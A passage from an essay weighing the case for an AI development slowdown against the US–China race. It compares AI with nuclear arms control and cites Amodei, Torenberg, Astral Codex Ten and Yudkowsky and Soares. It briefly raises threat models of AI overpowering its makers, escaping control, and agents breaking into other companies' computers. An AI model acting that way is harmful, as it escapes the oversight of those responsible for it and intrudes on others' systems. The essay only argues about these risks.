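Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people who build AI now think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Governments face the same problem. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that when Amodei published his essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds that many American policymakers likewise believe the first country to reach something like AGI will turn it into a strategic advantage.

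This is the main case for speed, but Torenberg's essay is often closer to a case for government control. He imagines a private company that invents the atomic bomb and lets Truman use it only on the company's conditions. He compares this to Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military use of its models. Torenberg argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, the remaining choice is whom to trust with such weapons, not whether to build them.

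That may be true of models that already exist, but it doesn't settle whether to build the next one. The atomic bomb already existed in 1949, but Truman still had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The US government has also delayed AI models despite its stated opposition to a slowdown. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model, according to Fortune (2026). The government seems to object mainly to delays that might help China.

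Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* has the best reply to the argument from rivalry. If AI is like electricity or cars, a country that falls two years behind will have slightly worse AI and can catch up. If AI could improve itself overnight until it overpowered everyone, its makers would have no time to check that it still obeyed them, so they would gain nothing by being first. The race doesn't justify neglecting safety in either case.

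The reply leaves out cases in between. A country might gain a large lead in cyberattacks or weapons design from AI that stays under control, and the essay concedes that better AI could change the outcome of a badly timed war. Rivalry is therefore a reason not to fall far behind, but a poor reason to build a system that nobody can control.

A rival might also agree to wait. Wagman (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026) argues that the two countries could make a pact without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Korea Times points to their November 2024 agreement that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. That is a weak precedent, because neither government gave up anything it wanted and neither can check whether the other is complying. Wagman's brakes would need inspection methods that researchers are still developing.

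The terms matter as well. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Alberto notes that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and provoke an arms race. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the American plan of 1946.

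In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests emphasising what both sides could lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei's essay mentions. But those talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. If the United States wants a deal while it is still ahead, it will probably have to offer China more than it offered the Soviet Union in 1946.

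### Could AI help to control both technologies?

Waiting to build AI might deprive people of a tool they need to control both AI and nuclear technology. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. AI could also help with nuclear safeguards, for instance by searching satellite images for hidden enrichment plants, though it could not make a government let inspectors in.

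Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can solve its own control problem. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that aligning a superintelligence is so difficult that only a very capable AI that was already well aligned could help. People also have no good way to check its answers. This is a strong objection to building superintelligence first and then asking it for a solution.

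This argument is less convincing against using weaker models for smaller tasks whose results people can check. One commenter whom thezvi quotes used to think a pause was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knows. He now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome. If he is right, AI's help with safety research is a reason to pause after models become useful for that work but before they become too capable to control. Developers might not stop in time, however, because the skills that make an agent useful for research can also help it break into other companies' computers.

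### Do the differences weaken the argument?

Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI that they think make AI harder to manage. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than people, and they do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make their own plans. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Scientists understand the weapons well, and building one does not let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later. No investors are paying companies to multiply the world's arsenal tenfold every year. People also broadly agree that nuclear weapons kill, and leaders work hard to avoid nuclear war.

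Yudkowsky and Soares say AI may have one advantage over nuclear reactors, because developers who fully understood their systems could choose much about how those systems think, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They add that nobody is close to that level of understanding.

If the list is right, it strengthens premise 2, but it also makes the nuclear record less informative. Failing at an easy task is good evidence about a harder one only if the two tasks have something in common. Governments have to limit who has either technology, so if they struggled to contain uranium, they will probably struggle more with software. But nuclear history isn't evidence about whether people could control a machine that makes its own plans, because nuclear weapons don't make plans. Evidence about that danger has to come from theory or from experiments with AI. The list therefore supports the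 general case for waiting more than it supports the mastery argument.

The two differences about public opinion could also disappear. Governments could come to fear superintelligence as they fear nuclear war, and the signatures of more than 1,200 AI company employees suggest that opinion inside the industry has already moved.

Critics of the comparison point to other differences. Klyman and Piliero doubt that rules for a weapon owned by a few governments will suit a general-purpose technology in private hands. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

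Klyman and Piliero also reject premise 1, since they think governments largely succeeded in preventing the use and spread of nuclear weapons. Yet they expect efforts to control AI to be only a fraction as successful. So someone can reject premise 1 and still doubt that people can control AI.

AI can serve hospitals and schools as well as armies, so delaying it would give up more benefits than delaying the hydrogen bomb would have. That makes broad limits on AI harder to justify. They would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors cannot treat every large computer as a possible weapon. Both are reasons to limit any delay to the most capable systems and let ordinary uses continue.
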